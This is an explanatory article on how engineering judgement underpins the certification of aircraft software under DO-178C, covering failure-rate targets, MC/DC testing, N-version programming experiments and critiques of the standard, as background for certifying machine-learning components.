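# Engineering judgement in the safety assessment of machine learning for certified aircraft software

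## How aircraft software is approved and where judgement enters

Engineering judgement is a conclusion about safety that rests on the knowledge and experience of qualified people rather than on direct measurement or proof. Aviation authorities depend on it when they approve the software in flight controls, engines, displays and warning systems. The worst failures on an aircraft must be so rare that no affordable test programme could measure their rate. The authorities therefore ask mainly whether the developer built and checked the software by rules that experts consider sufficient. Engineers have developed those rules since the early 1980s for programs that people write line by line. Companies now want to install neural networks, whose behaviour comes from data, and regulators, standards committees and critics disagree about how much of the existing practice applies to them.

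### Authorities and accepted methods

Certification is an aviation authority's legal finding that an aircraft or its equipment meets the safety rules. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The rules are short. For large aeroplanes, the main US rule on systems requires any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" and forbids designs in which a single failure could cause one. It leaves open how a company should show that its design meets these requirements.

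A means of compliance fills that gap. It is a method the authority accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. For aircraft systems in general, the method appears in the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance without the force of law. On its first page, the FAA describes this guidance as a supplement to engineering and operational judgement, which it treats as "the basis of any showing of compliance".

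The accepted method for software is the standard DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) both present it as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. *AMC 20-115D* adds that an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it product by product.

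Some designs are too new for the published guidance to cover, so the authorities decide case by case. An FAA issue paper records a question about one project and the agency's position on it. EASA can write a special condition, an extra rule for a product whose novel features the existing rules do not cover. It wrote one for small aircraft that take off vertically. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that the limit on catastrophic failures for these aircraft in the "Enhanced" category is one in a billion flight hours, the same as for airliners.

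### From a hazard to an assurance level

Work towards approval of an aircraft system starts before anyone writes its software. The manufacturer's engineers list the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. This is called a functional hazard assessment. The FAA uses a predictive windshear system, which warns pilots of a sudden change of wind ahead, to show that complicated software can have simple failures: false alerts, misleading information, and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

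The engineers then classify each failure by its effects. A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins, and a major one reduces them significantly. A hazardous failure reduces them by a large amount, or burdens the crew so heavily that they cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately. A catastrophic failure kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

Nobody measures the difference between "significant" and "large", and the FAA calls this step "necessarily qualitative". The step relies on experienced engineering judgement to make sure that the list of failures is complete. Yet the class determines how often the failure may happen and the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how rigorous development must be. In the table below, the probabilities are the FAA's, and the counts of objectives (the results a developer must show under DO-178C) come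 from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing avionics software.

| Class of failure | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | On the order of 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) | D | 26 |
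| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 |

If the engineers class misleading windshear information as major, the system is allowed to fail in that way about once in 100,000 flight hours, and in the simplest case its software is assigned level C. If they class it as hazardous instead, the permitted probability is a hundred times lower and the software is assigned level B.

The table's probability of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a failure of the system, not to the level A software in it. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of physical parts. The FAA gives a simple example with two faults. The first is hidden, and regular checks keep the chance that it is present down to 1 in 1,000. The second occurs once in a million flight hours. If the two are independent, the chance of both together is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

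That multiplication includes no figure for software, because testing could not establish one low enough. The FAA treats a mistake in requirements, design or code as an "error", which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. It addresses errors through development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

Even the figure of one in a billion began as a judgement. According to the FAA, the British officials who certified Concorde in the 1960s assumed that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours. They roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all such accidents together. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check them against that ceiling was laborious, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred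 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The FAA keeps the 10⁻⁹ value because aircraft designed under it, with the other safeguards, have had an acceptable record. However, it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur. For simple and conventional equipment, engineers may judge a catastrophic failure extremely improbable without a calculation, based on redundancy, isolation and the technology's reliability record. They may also conclude that a part cannot fail in a particular way if "any knowledgeable, experienced person" would conclude the same, but the FAA bars them from using probabilities to reach that conclusion.

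### What developers must show under DO-178C

RTCA, a US standards body, published the first version of DO-178 in 1982. A joint committee of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, finished the current version in 2011. That version is organised around objectives and describes activities that would meet them, but a developer may propose other activities.

At level D the developer must show, in essence, that the high-level requirements (statements of what the software is to do) are sound and that the finished program meets them. Level C adds 36 objectives, largely because it also covers the low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code, and the source code itself. Level B adds seven more. Level A adds only two, but more of its objectives must involve someone independent of the work's author. Rapita Systems counts 33 such objectives at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level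 C.

More than half of the objectives concern verification; Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) count 43 such objectives in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. Much of this work depends on traceability, a documented link in both directions between requirements, code and tests. A reviewer of the windshear software should be able to start from the line that triggers the alert and find the requirement behind it, or start from the requirement and find the line and its tests.

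Testers write their tests from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reports the standards committee's reasons for not writing them from the code. A tester who starts from the code tends to treat whatever it does as correct, and has no way to notice a requirement that nobody implemented.

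Tests written from requirements can miss code that no requirement called for. Teams look for such code by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the program's code or logic the tests have exercised. If some code never ran, the team must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

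Suppose the windshear program has to sound the alert when the radar detects shear (R) and the aircraft is either taking off (T) or on its landing approach (L). The decision is R and (T or L). Four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | R: shear detected | T: taking off | L: on approach | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | alert |
| 2 | false | true | false | no alert |
| 3 | true | false | false | no alert |
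| 4 | true | false | true | alert |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in R but give different results, so R independently affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for T, and tests 3 and 4 show it for L.

Trying every combination would take eight tests. In general, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of level A software from five airborne units, in which two expressions had 36 or more conditions. With 36 independent conditions, testing every combination would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

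However, full MC/DC does not prove that a decision is right. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes (R and T) or L, the alert sounds on every approach, whether or not there is shear. All four tests still pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty line too. Replacing test 2 with a case where the aircraft is on approach and there is no shear would reveal the mistake. Paired with test 4, this case isolates R in the intended decision just as well as test 2 does. A tester who works from the requirements ought to include it anyway, since approaches without shear happen every day. But coverage is 100 per cent without it, so a person has to decide whether the tests are good enough.

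### Three kinds of judgement

That decision belongs to the developer. Two other groups make judgements of their own in the same approval, and they answer for different things.

The committee that writes the standard judges that its objectives, taken together, are enough, and there is a good case for trusting that judgement. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes such standards as the careful, incremental work of engineers, regulators and specialists who had to agree. The committee behind DO-178C could also draw on experience with the previous version, in use since 1992. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), the revision started from the view that the old version had struck the right balance between effort and confidence, and that the new one should make improvements "without raising the bar".

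The reasoning behind the objectives is harder to find. Pothon reports that the committee meant to write a rationale for each objective early on, which would have helped settle arguments about the text, but the rationale came too late for that and went into a companion document. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out to reconstruct the argument implicit in DO-178C, and also consulted the companion document. At level D, for example, the high-level requirements must be accurate and consistent, comply with the system's requirements, and trace back to them. Neither DO-178C nor the companion document explains why these properties are enough, and Holloway and Graydon could write only that showing them "is sufficient for Level D software".

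Holloway and Graydon also point out that the committee takes the safety of the requirements as given. DO-178C covers whether software correctly does what its requirements state, and leaves the safety of those requirements to the separate safety assessment, which began with the list of windshear failures.

A developer's judgement concerns one product, such as whether an assumption holds or a set of tests is adequate. It covers the severity classes as well as the choice of test 2. The FAA wants applicants to state and justify their assumptions. If they cannot validate an important assumption, they should build in extra caution or show that the conclusion holds without it. The agency does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error, so a developer who assumes the crew will react correctly must consult pilots, engineers and human factors specialists, and may have to confirm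 their view in a simulator or in flight.

The certifier judges whether the evidence is acceptable. Under the FAA's software circular, the company submits certain documents, including its plan for the software, and makes the rest available on request. The FAA may choose not to take part in this liaison, in which case the company can treat the liaison objectives as met once it has produced the required documents. Certifiers who do examine the evidence are free to find it unconvincing. In its first circular on system safety, in 1982, the FAA described methods of analysis as tools to "supplement, but not replace, the judgment of the FAA certification personnel". The FAA still holds that meeting the numerical limits is some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough.

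A developer's misjudgement affects one product, and a certifier may catch it. But if the committee is wrong about what suffices, unsafe software can enter service on any aircraft that relies on the standard, even when developers and certifiers follow it correctly.

### Software that learns from data

A neural network is a program that passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In supervised learning, developers collect examples with the correct answers. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, gives the example of images in which people have labelled the aeroplanes, birds and drones. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close to the labels.

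These examples are the training data. They are only a sample of the inputs the network will receive in service, so developers set aside other examples as test data. Results on the test data indicate how well the network performs on inputs it was not trained on, which is called generalisation.

Developers can fix the weights before installation. The resulting frozen model does not change in use and, as The Air Current notes, can give the same output every time for the same input. The first certification efforts concentrate on frozen models and leave aside systems that keep learning in flight. The code that runs a frozen model is short and contains few decisions, and almost everything that distinguishes one network from another is in the weights. As a result, a single random test input can be enough for 100 per cent code coverage, as Dmitriev and colleagues report.

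## 1982–1993: Why development rules replaced measured failure rates

Between 1980 and 1992, committees wrote the rules that set the objectives a neural network's code can easily meet. The committee behind the second version of the rules also looked for a way to give software a failure rate, as engineers do for a pump or a relay, but found no method it trusted. Two papers published in 1993 explained why better statistics were unlikely to help.

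### Three versions in ten years

RTCA set up its first committee on avionics software in May 1980. EUROCAE formed a working group the same year, and the two bodies developed common guidance, which RTCA published as DO-178 in January 1982. *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), a Boeing presentation, describes this version as a set of best practices. Applicants had to satisfy its intent, but it listed no specific objectives and did not explain how to do so. It classed software as critical, essential or non-essential, according to the function the software served.

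Users soon agreed that DO-178 needed revision. It did not discuss the software development process, and companies could not tell which documents the authorities expected to see. A second committee wrote DO-178A between 1983 and 1985, with strict requirements for the process and its records. Many companies were then producing avionics software for the first time and had little idea how to satisfy the standard. Elliott reports that projects failed because applicants and authorities misunderstood each other, and that certification varied widely by region.

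DO-178B, developed from 1989 to 1992, replaced the three categories with levels A to E, put much more weight on tests derived from requirements, and required more documentation. Rapita Systems calls it a total rewrite of the earlier, prescriptive versions.

Volunteers wrote all three versions and settled the text by consensus, though Elliott remarks that the meaning of "consensus" changes as the work goes on. In its foreword to DO-178B, RTCA describes its findings as recommendations, which become government policy only if an agency with legal authority adopts them. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, sees real strength in this arrangement because the meetings are open to the public by law and people from every interested party contribute their experience. He also notes that committees generally do not record their reasoning, a drawback already seen with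 DO-178C. Their consensus shows that experienced people could accept the rules, but it is weaker evidence of how rarely the resulting software will fail, because the committees had no measured failure rates to settle that question.

### Software drops out of the calculation

In 1982 the FAA attached numbers to the terms in its safety rule, including a limit of 10⁻⁹ for "extremely improbable" events. Under the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), engineers could treat such an event as if it would never happen, unless they judged otherwise. The agency described its numerical ranges as goals and let them overlap because probability estimates are inexact.

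The limits applied to failure conditions, which could result from design errors as well as broken parts. Taken literally, they required a programming mistake that could bring down an aircraft to be as rare as any other cause.

The DO-178A committee hoped to set numerical requirements, and examined techniques for estimating the probability of errors that remain after verification. It concluded that no existing technique was trustworthy enough for this purpose, so it set no such requirements. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes this conclusion and cites a 1992 draft of DO-178B for the same position. DO-178C still gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data such as defect detection rates, again because of a lack of confidence in the results (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

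The FAA took the same position when it revised its circular in 1988. The agency considered it "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing, and referred applicants to DO-178A. It told engineers to ignore software complexity when deciding whether a system was complex enough to need a structured safety analysis, since DO-178A would address that complexity.

Certifiers knew they could not fully verify the software they approved. The British Civil Aviation Authority had approved the Airbus A320, the airliner that began civil aviation's dependence on digital electronics for flight itself. *Design for Validation* reports that Brian Perry, the authority's head of avionics and electrical systems, conceded that there were things about the A320's software that the authority was "not able to establish to a fully verifiable level".

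### How long a test would have to run

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what such a measurement would take. They begin by explaining why software can have a failure rate. The circumstances that trigger a fault arise unpredictably, so there is some probability in each hour of flight that a faulty program will meet them. This is their reply to the argument that a program is either correct or incorrect and so has no failure rate. That argument rests on the fact that software does not wear out. Any fault is present from the first day and causes a failure every time the same circumstances arise.

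Suppose that each input has a small probability p of causing a failure, and that the program handles K inputs an hour. It gets through t hours without failing only if it handles all Kt inputs correctly, which has probability (1 − p)^(Kt). Because p is tiny and Kt is large, this is very nearly e^(−Kpt). Writing λ for Kp, the failure rate per hour, gives:

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

Now suppose a company wants 99 per cent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹. It runs the program for t hours and sees no failure. A program with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ could also have passed this test by luck, with probability e^(−10⁻⁹ × t), and a worse program would have had a smaller chance. The company must therefore keep going until that probability has fallen to 1 per cent:

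e^(−10⁻⁹ × t) = 0.01, so t = ln(100) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ hours

That is 4.6 billion hours without a single failure. The same formula gives the test time for each class of failure:

| Class of failure | Rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | With one copy | With 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 6 months | 2 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years | 6 months |
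| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,250 years | 53 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 5,250 years |

Published figures for the testing time needed depend on the failure target and the number of copies tested. In slides for the same 2011 talk, Rushby gives 114,000 years, which is a billion hours. A program exactly at the limit would still have a 37 per cent chance of running that long without failing. Butler and Finelli consider a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running, they calculate an expected wait of about 114 years for the first failure. A test that could reliably tell such a system from one ten times worse would need three failures and 342 years. They add that the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

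The table also indicates that the difficulty does not extend to major failures. A hundred copies running for six months could in principle support a claim at that level, provided that inputs occurred as often in testing as they do in service. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who only follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

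Speeding up the test helps only when a system rarely receives inputs. If it receives one input a day and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's stricter target takes about 16 months of testing instead of more than a million years. This could suit rarely used equipment, such as an emergency shutdown system. Flight controls take ten inputs a second or more, so testing at that speed would save no time. Testers must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program.

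Researchers also hoped to extrapolate from debugging. Programs fail less often as programmers remove faults, and a "reliability growth model" fits a curve to that improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. A flight control program with ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued, programmers would reach that level after removing 23 faults, but they would need about 340,000 years of testing to find the last one. Across the experiment's six programs, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

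Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate. Testers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A further worry for safety-critical software is that a correction can introduce a new and worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini consider another long run without failure the only evidence that it has not.

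### What an assessor has to believe beforehand

The software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor should expect of software that has completed a test without failing. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. The assessor starts with a "prior", a set of beliefs about the failure rate held before the test, and revises those beliefs as evidence arrives.

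Imagine an assessor who has no idea what λ is and treats all values as equally likely. The program then runs for t₀ hours without failing. By Bayes' theorem, the assessor's revised belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates more strongly the longer the test has run. To find the chance of surviving another t hours, one averages e^(−λt) over that belief:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

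where the integral runs from zero to infinity. If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting a million. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch the program run for a billion hours.

The paper calls such complete ignorance unrealistic, so it also considers an assessor with definite beliefs. Suppose the program has run for 1,000 hours and the assessor wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million without failing. In one example, the assessor must have put that chance at 46 per cent before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

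These priors are open to criticism because they spread belief smoothly over possible failure rates and give no weight to the possibility that the program has no faults, an assumption that later Bayesian work changed. But changing the prior does not alter Littlewood and Strigini's main point that, when the target failure rate is several orders of magnitude lower than the test can demonstrate, something other than the test has to justify most of the confidence.

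A qualified person using engineering judgement might expect a product to be reliable because the company is experienced, its methods are sound and its earlier products have worked well. Littlewood and Strigini accept such beliefs as evidence but insist that they need their own scientific foundation, which they look for in the record of a development method. If the method has produced n products and all have met their reliability targets, then, with no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the chance that the next product will also meet its target is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 20 successes in 20 projects, there is still a 1 in 22 chance that the next product will miss its target.

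Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that someone knows all 20 products met a target nobody could measure, and that the new project resembles the old ones. Mathematical proof helps with some questions, but a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the system, not the real system. Combining a good track record with a long test without failures improves confidence, but not dramatically. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that judgement can justify modest claims of reliability but cannot by itself justify a claim of 10⁻⁹.

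They do not regard a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour as absurd in itself. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that rate gives about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They recommend designing systems so that safety does not depend on such extreme reliability in software. UK nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate backup systems. The choice was harder on aircraft because fly-by-wire controls, which pass the pilot's commands through computers, can also protect against some pilot errors. Rejecting the computers would have meant giving up that protection.

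### Independently written versions

N-version programming was one proposal that seemed to avoid the problem. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Each version would only need to be reliable to a level that testing could confirm. Engineers could then calculate the system's failure rate from those of the versions, as they do when they multiply the failure rates of two independent pumps.

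Butler and Finelli show how much combining several versions of a program could improve reliability if the versions failed independently. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, any given pair would fail together with probability 10⁻¹². Suppose the system fails whenever two versions fail together. There are three pairs, so the system would fail with probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run. At one run a second, each version would fail about once in 280 hours, and the system about once in 90 million hours.

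The Airbus A310 already had two separately written programs in the system that controls its slats and flaps, though a disagreement between them only disconnected the system and left the crew with backup procedures. However, nobody had properly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) set out to do so in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

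Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. A group at another institute had already used the problem in an experiment, so Knight and Leveson could remove ambiguities from the specification. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests.

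Knight and Leveson's experiment produced 27 versions of a program, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. They ran every version on one million random test cases and compared the 241 results from each run with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if the versions failed independently at their individual rates. The gap was far too large to be chance, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33 for rejecting independence at the 99 per cent level. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

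In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one version from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when independence would predict about two. Shared teaching therefore did not explain the joint failures. Programmers at both universities had made the same kinds of mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not in a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults found involved two or more programs.

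Littlewood and Strigini give a general reason to expect independently developed versions of a program to fail on some of the same inputs. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one version fails on an input, that suggests the input is hard, so a second version is more likely to fail on it too.

Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralise their result, which came from one application and programs of between 327 and 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies, although the most experienced real-time programmer among them also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson claimed only that a system might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicted, not that voting was useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered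 them. Littlewood and Strigini report that other experiments found several versions to be more reliable than one, but by much less than independence would imply.

The experiment removed the presumption of independence, and Butler and Finelli explain why no later experiment could restore it for critical software. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and joint failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour rather than the roughly 10⁻¹⁰ that independence would imply. Testers who ran the versions for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. To rule this out, they would have to measure the joint failure rate directly, which takes as long as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

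So a claim of independence at these levels is itself an engineering judgement. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models have made code cheap to produce. Cheaper code does not make joint failures quicker to measure, so the claim still rests on judgement.

### Do the rules deliver what nobody can measure?

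When software's failure rate cannot be measured, it may be reasonable to rely on good development practice instead. But the inability to measure the rate does not show that the software is safe enough, because it gives no information about what the rate is. The same reasoning would support any other set of rules equally well.

Butler and Finelli saw that the obstacle also prevents anyone from testing the rules. Researchers can compare development methods on programs that fail fairly often, but not on programs that fail once in a billion hours, and a method that does better on the first kind might do worse on the second. Any choice between methods for the most critical software must therefore rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. Butler and Finelli saw two ways out, lowering the reliability requirement or giving up on measuring reliability, and found neither appealing.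 Littlewood and Strigini, more bluntly, took the standard's position to be that a very low failure probability is required and that, since nobody can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

The objectives in DO-178B concern whether the program is correct rather than how often the system fails. Rushby counts 65 objectives at level B and 66 at level A, although the permitted failure rate of the system is a hundred times lower at level A. Level A also requires more independent checking, but nobody had derived the hundredfold improvement from the additional work.

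The committees had said openly that they could not make that connection. Their treatment of software also had a precedent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that certification calculations had traditionally counted only physical hardware failures and left out design mistakes. Engineers could plausibly argue that their designs were almost certainly correct when those designs were simple and changed little from one aircraft to the next, but complex software made that argument much harder to sustain.

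The best defence of the rules came later, from experience in service. Rushby, writing in 2011, before the 737 MAX accidents, could find no crash in passenger service that anyone had ascribed to a software error. Software had also prevented accidents, because warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain had largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had once caused half of all deaths in aviation. On this view, the record of millions of flights was the only test that mattered, and it supported the committees' judgement.

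In his slides, Rushby offers two readings of the safety record, and he did not know which was right. If only crashes count, airliners had flown enough hours to support a software failure rate below 10⁻⁹, and DO-178B may have delivered it. If serious incidents count too, the rate may be only around 10⁻⁷, a hundred times worse. Serious incidents include an Airbus A340's fuel emergency near Amsterdam in 2005 and an A330's in-flight upset near Learmonth, in Western Australia, in 2008, after its software let faulty sensor values through. Rushby considered the Learmonth upset an accident likely to be blamed on software.

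Rushby reports that investigators always traced the problems in these incidents to flawed requirements, made worse by unexpected interactions after the initial failure. The standard leaves the safety of requirements to the separate safety assessment, so it appears to have worked well within its own scope.

It is also hard to say how much of the service record is due to the standard. Manufacturers test complete aircraft extensively, and although the software receives no formal credit for this testing, Rushby suspects that much of the assurance may come from it. He also attributes some of the record to the investigation of every accident and incident, the small number of experienced suppliers, and the close involvement of companies such as Boeing and Airbus with those suppliers. Engineers who work for the manufacturers but have FAA approval to act on its behalf do much of the checking, and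 they may know their systems better than an outsider could. The service record is evidence for the combination of the standard and these other factors, so it does not show what would happen if one stayed the same and the others changed.

The service record also could not have justified the first approvals, because it did not yet exist. Its value as evidence for each new system depends on how closely the new software resembles the old. Rushby thinks this has favoured aviation, where designs change in steps 10 or 20 years apart. But Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs, and could not say how far success with an automatic landing system should raise confidence in fly-by-wire controls.

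## 2001–2017: Critics ask for evidence that the rules work

By 2001, developers had been using DO-178B for nine years. Nobody could measure whether level A software failed less than once in a billion hours, but researchers could try cruder checks, such as comparing software from different levels, looking for faults that verification had missed, or asking why the committee had chosen its objectives. Several critics tried such checks over the next 16 years. Most thought that aircraft software had a good safety record, but they objected that nobody could say which parts of the practice were responsible for it, or whether it would last if those parts changed.

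### Comparing the levels

Standards in several industries use levels of rigour like those in DO-178B. In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) asked how much evidence anyone could find that risk varies with the level, and so that the extra work at higher levels makes a difference. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly write in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers usually show software is fit for use mainly by appealing to the standard, and add evidence such as test results.

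McDermid saw advantages in evidence about the product itself. For the windshear program, this could mean an analysis showing that no path through the code suppresses the alert while the radar detects shear, rather than records showing that the team followed its plans. But he concluded that neither kind of evidence could readily show that developers had reduced the risk from software until it was "as low as reasonably practicable", a common principle in safety engineering.

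Some data on the levels appeared at about the same time. Andy German had used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to count anomalies in software from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. He compared the counts by programming language and by level. Daniels (2014) quotes the results in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*. Software in C had consistently high anomaly rates. SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that tools can analyse more thoroughly, had the lowest rate, at one anomaly in every 250 lines. German found no significant difference between levels A and B.

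The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a paper by German and Gavin Mooney for the same finding and adds that the anomalies included many serious, safety-related defects. These defects had survived certification at both levels.

The comparison is only weak evidence against the levels as a whole. Level A of DO-178B had only one more objective than level B, so software at the two levels might be similar even if the levels work. Comparing level A with level D would have been more revealing. A count of anomalies is also a poor guide to how often software fails, because some faults cause an error only once in thousands of years. German's result is still evidence against the idea that the extra work at level A makes code noticeably cleaner.

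Most of that extra work is MC/DC testing. The National Research Council therefore inferred that MC/DC, at least as carried out on this software, does little to help find the serious defects that remain. In a survey it cites, 59 per cent of respondents said MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors and 12 per cent said it never did. Three-quarters called its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive.

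### The National Academies' report

The council is part of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Its committee looked at software in aviation, medicine, defence, voting and other fields, and found that evidence for the effectiveness of certification schemes was "hard to come by".

There was some discouraging evidence from computer security. Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and finished about three years after the product's release. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft instead added practical steps during development, such as analysing likely attacks and scanning the code with tools. Even before it was evaluated under the scheme, Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000. One member of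 the committee had worked on this at Microsoft, and two versions of one company's product are a small sample. Still, the example shows that an expensive and respected process can miss what its users care about. The evaluators examined security features, while most of the improvement came from fewer coding errors.

Nobody had made a similar comparison for aircraft software. Aviation's process had a much better reputation, and many people credited it for the industry's safety record. The council agreed that the record was excellent but did not think it proved that any particular part of DO-178B was necessary or worth its cost. It suggested that the benefit might come from the working culture around the standard. Developers who know that many lives depend on their code tend to act cautiously, distrust their intuition and welcome criticism. Elaborate procedures could encourage these habits even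 if they found few faults.

The committee also found that DO-178B was too imprecise to settle disagreements between evaluators. One evaluator might be satisfied with a checklist, while another might draw on personal experience to list many deficiencies in the same work. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents said approving authorities were inconsistent. Extra guidance and training had since made certifiers more consistent.

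The council wanted developers to state their claims about a system explicitly, provide evidence for them, and have enough expertise to construct a rigorous argument connecting the two. Few if any certification schemes required all of this. Ten years later, Thomas (2017) was still asking in *Safety-Critical Systems* whether the standards met these recommendations.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

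DO-178B required plenty of evidence but did not state the argument connecting it to safety. Rushby describes writing a standard as a social process in which a committee in effect builds a general safety argument for a whole class of systems. That argument presumably shapes the debate about what evidence to require, but the committee publishes only the list of requirements.

An applicant therefore cannot easily tell when the general argument does not fit a particular system. The standard may require too much in some areas and too little in others. This mismatch may go unnoticed because the applicant only has to show that the evidence satisfies the standard.

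The missing reasons also make it hard to replace one method with another. DO-178B allows an alternative if it satisfies the "intent" of an objective, but the intent of most objectives is not written down. Rushby gives MC/DC as an example. Its obvious purpose is to make testing thorough, but it also forces engineers to write detailed requirements, because testers have to derive their tests from the requirements and still exercise every condition in the code. If the windshear requirements said only "warn the crew of dangerous shear", testers could not derive separate tests for take-off and approach. MC/DC also exposes code that no test can reach, which may run in circumstances nobody foresaw.

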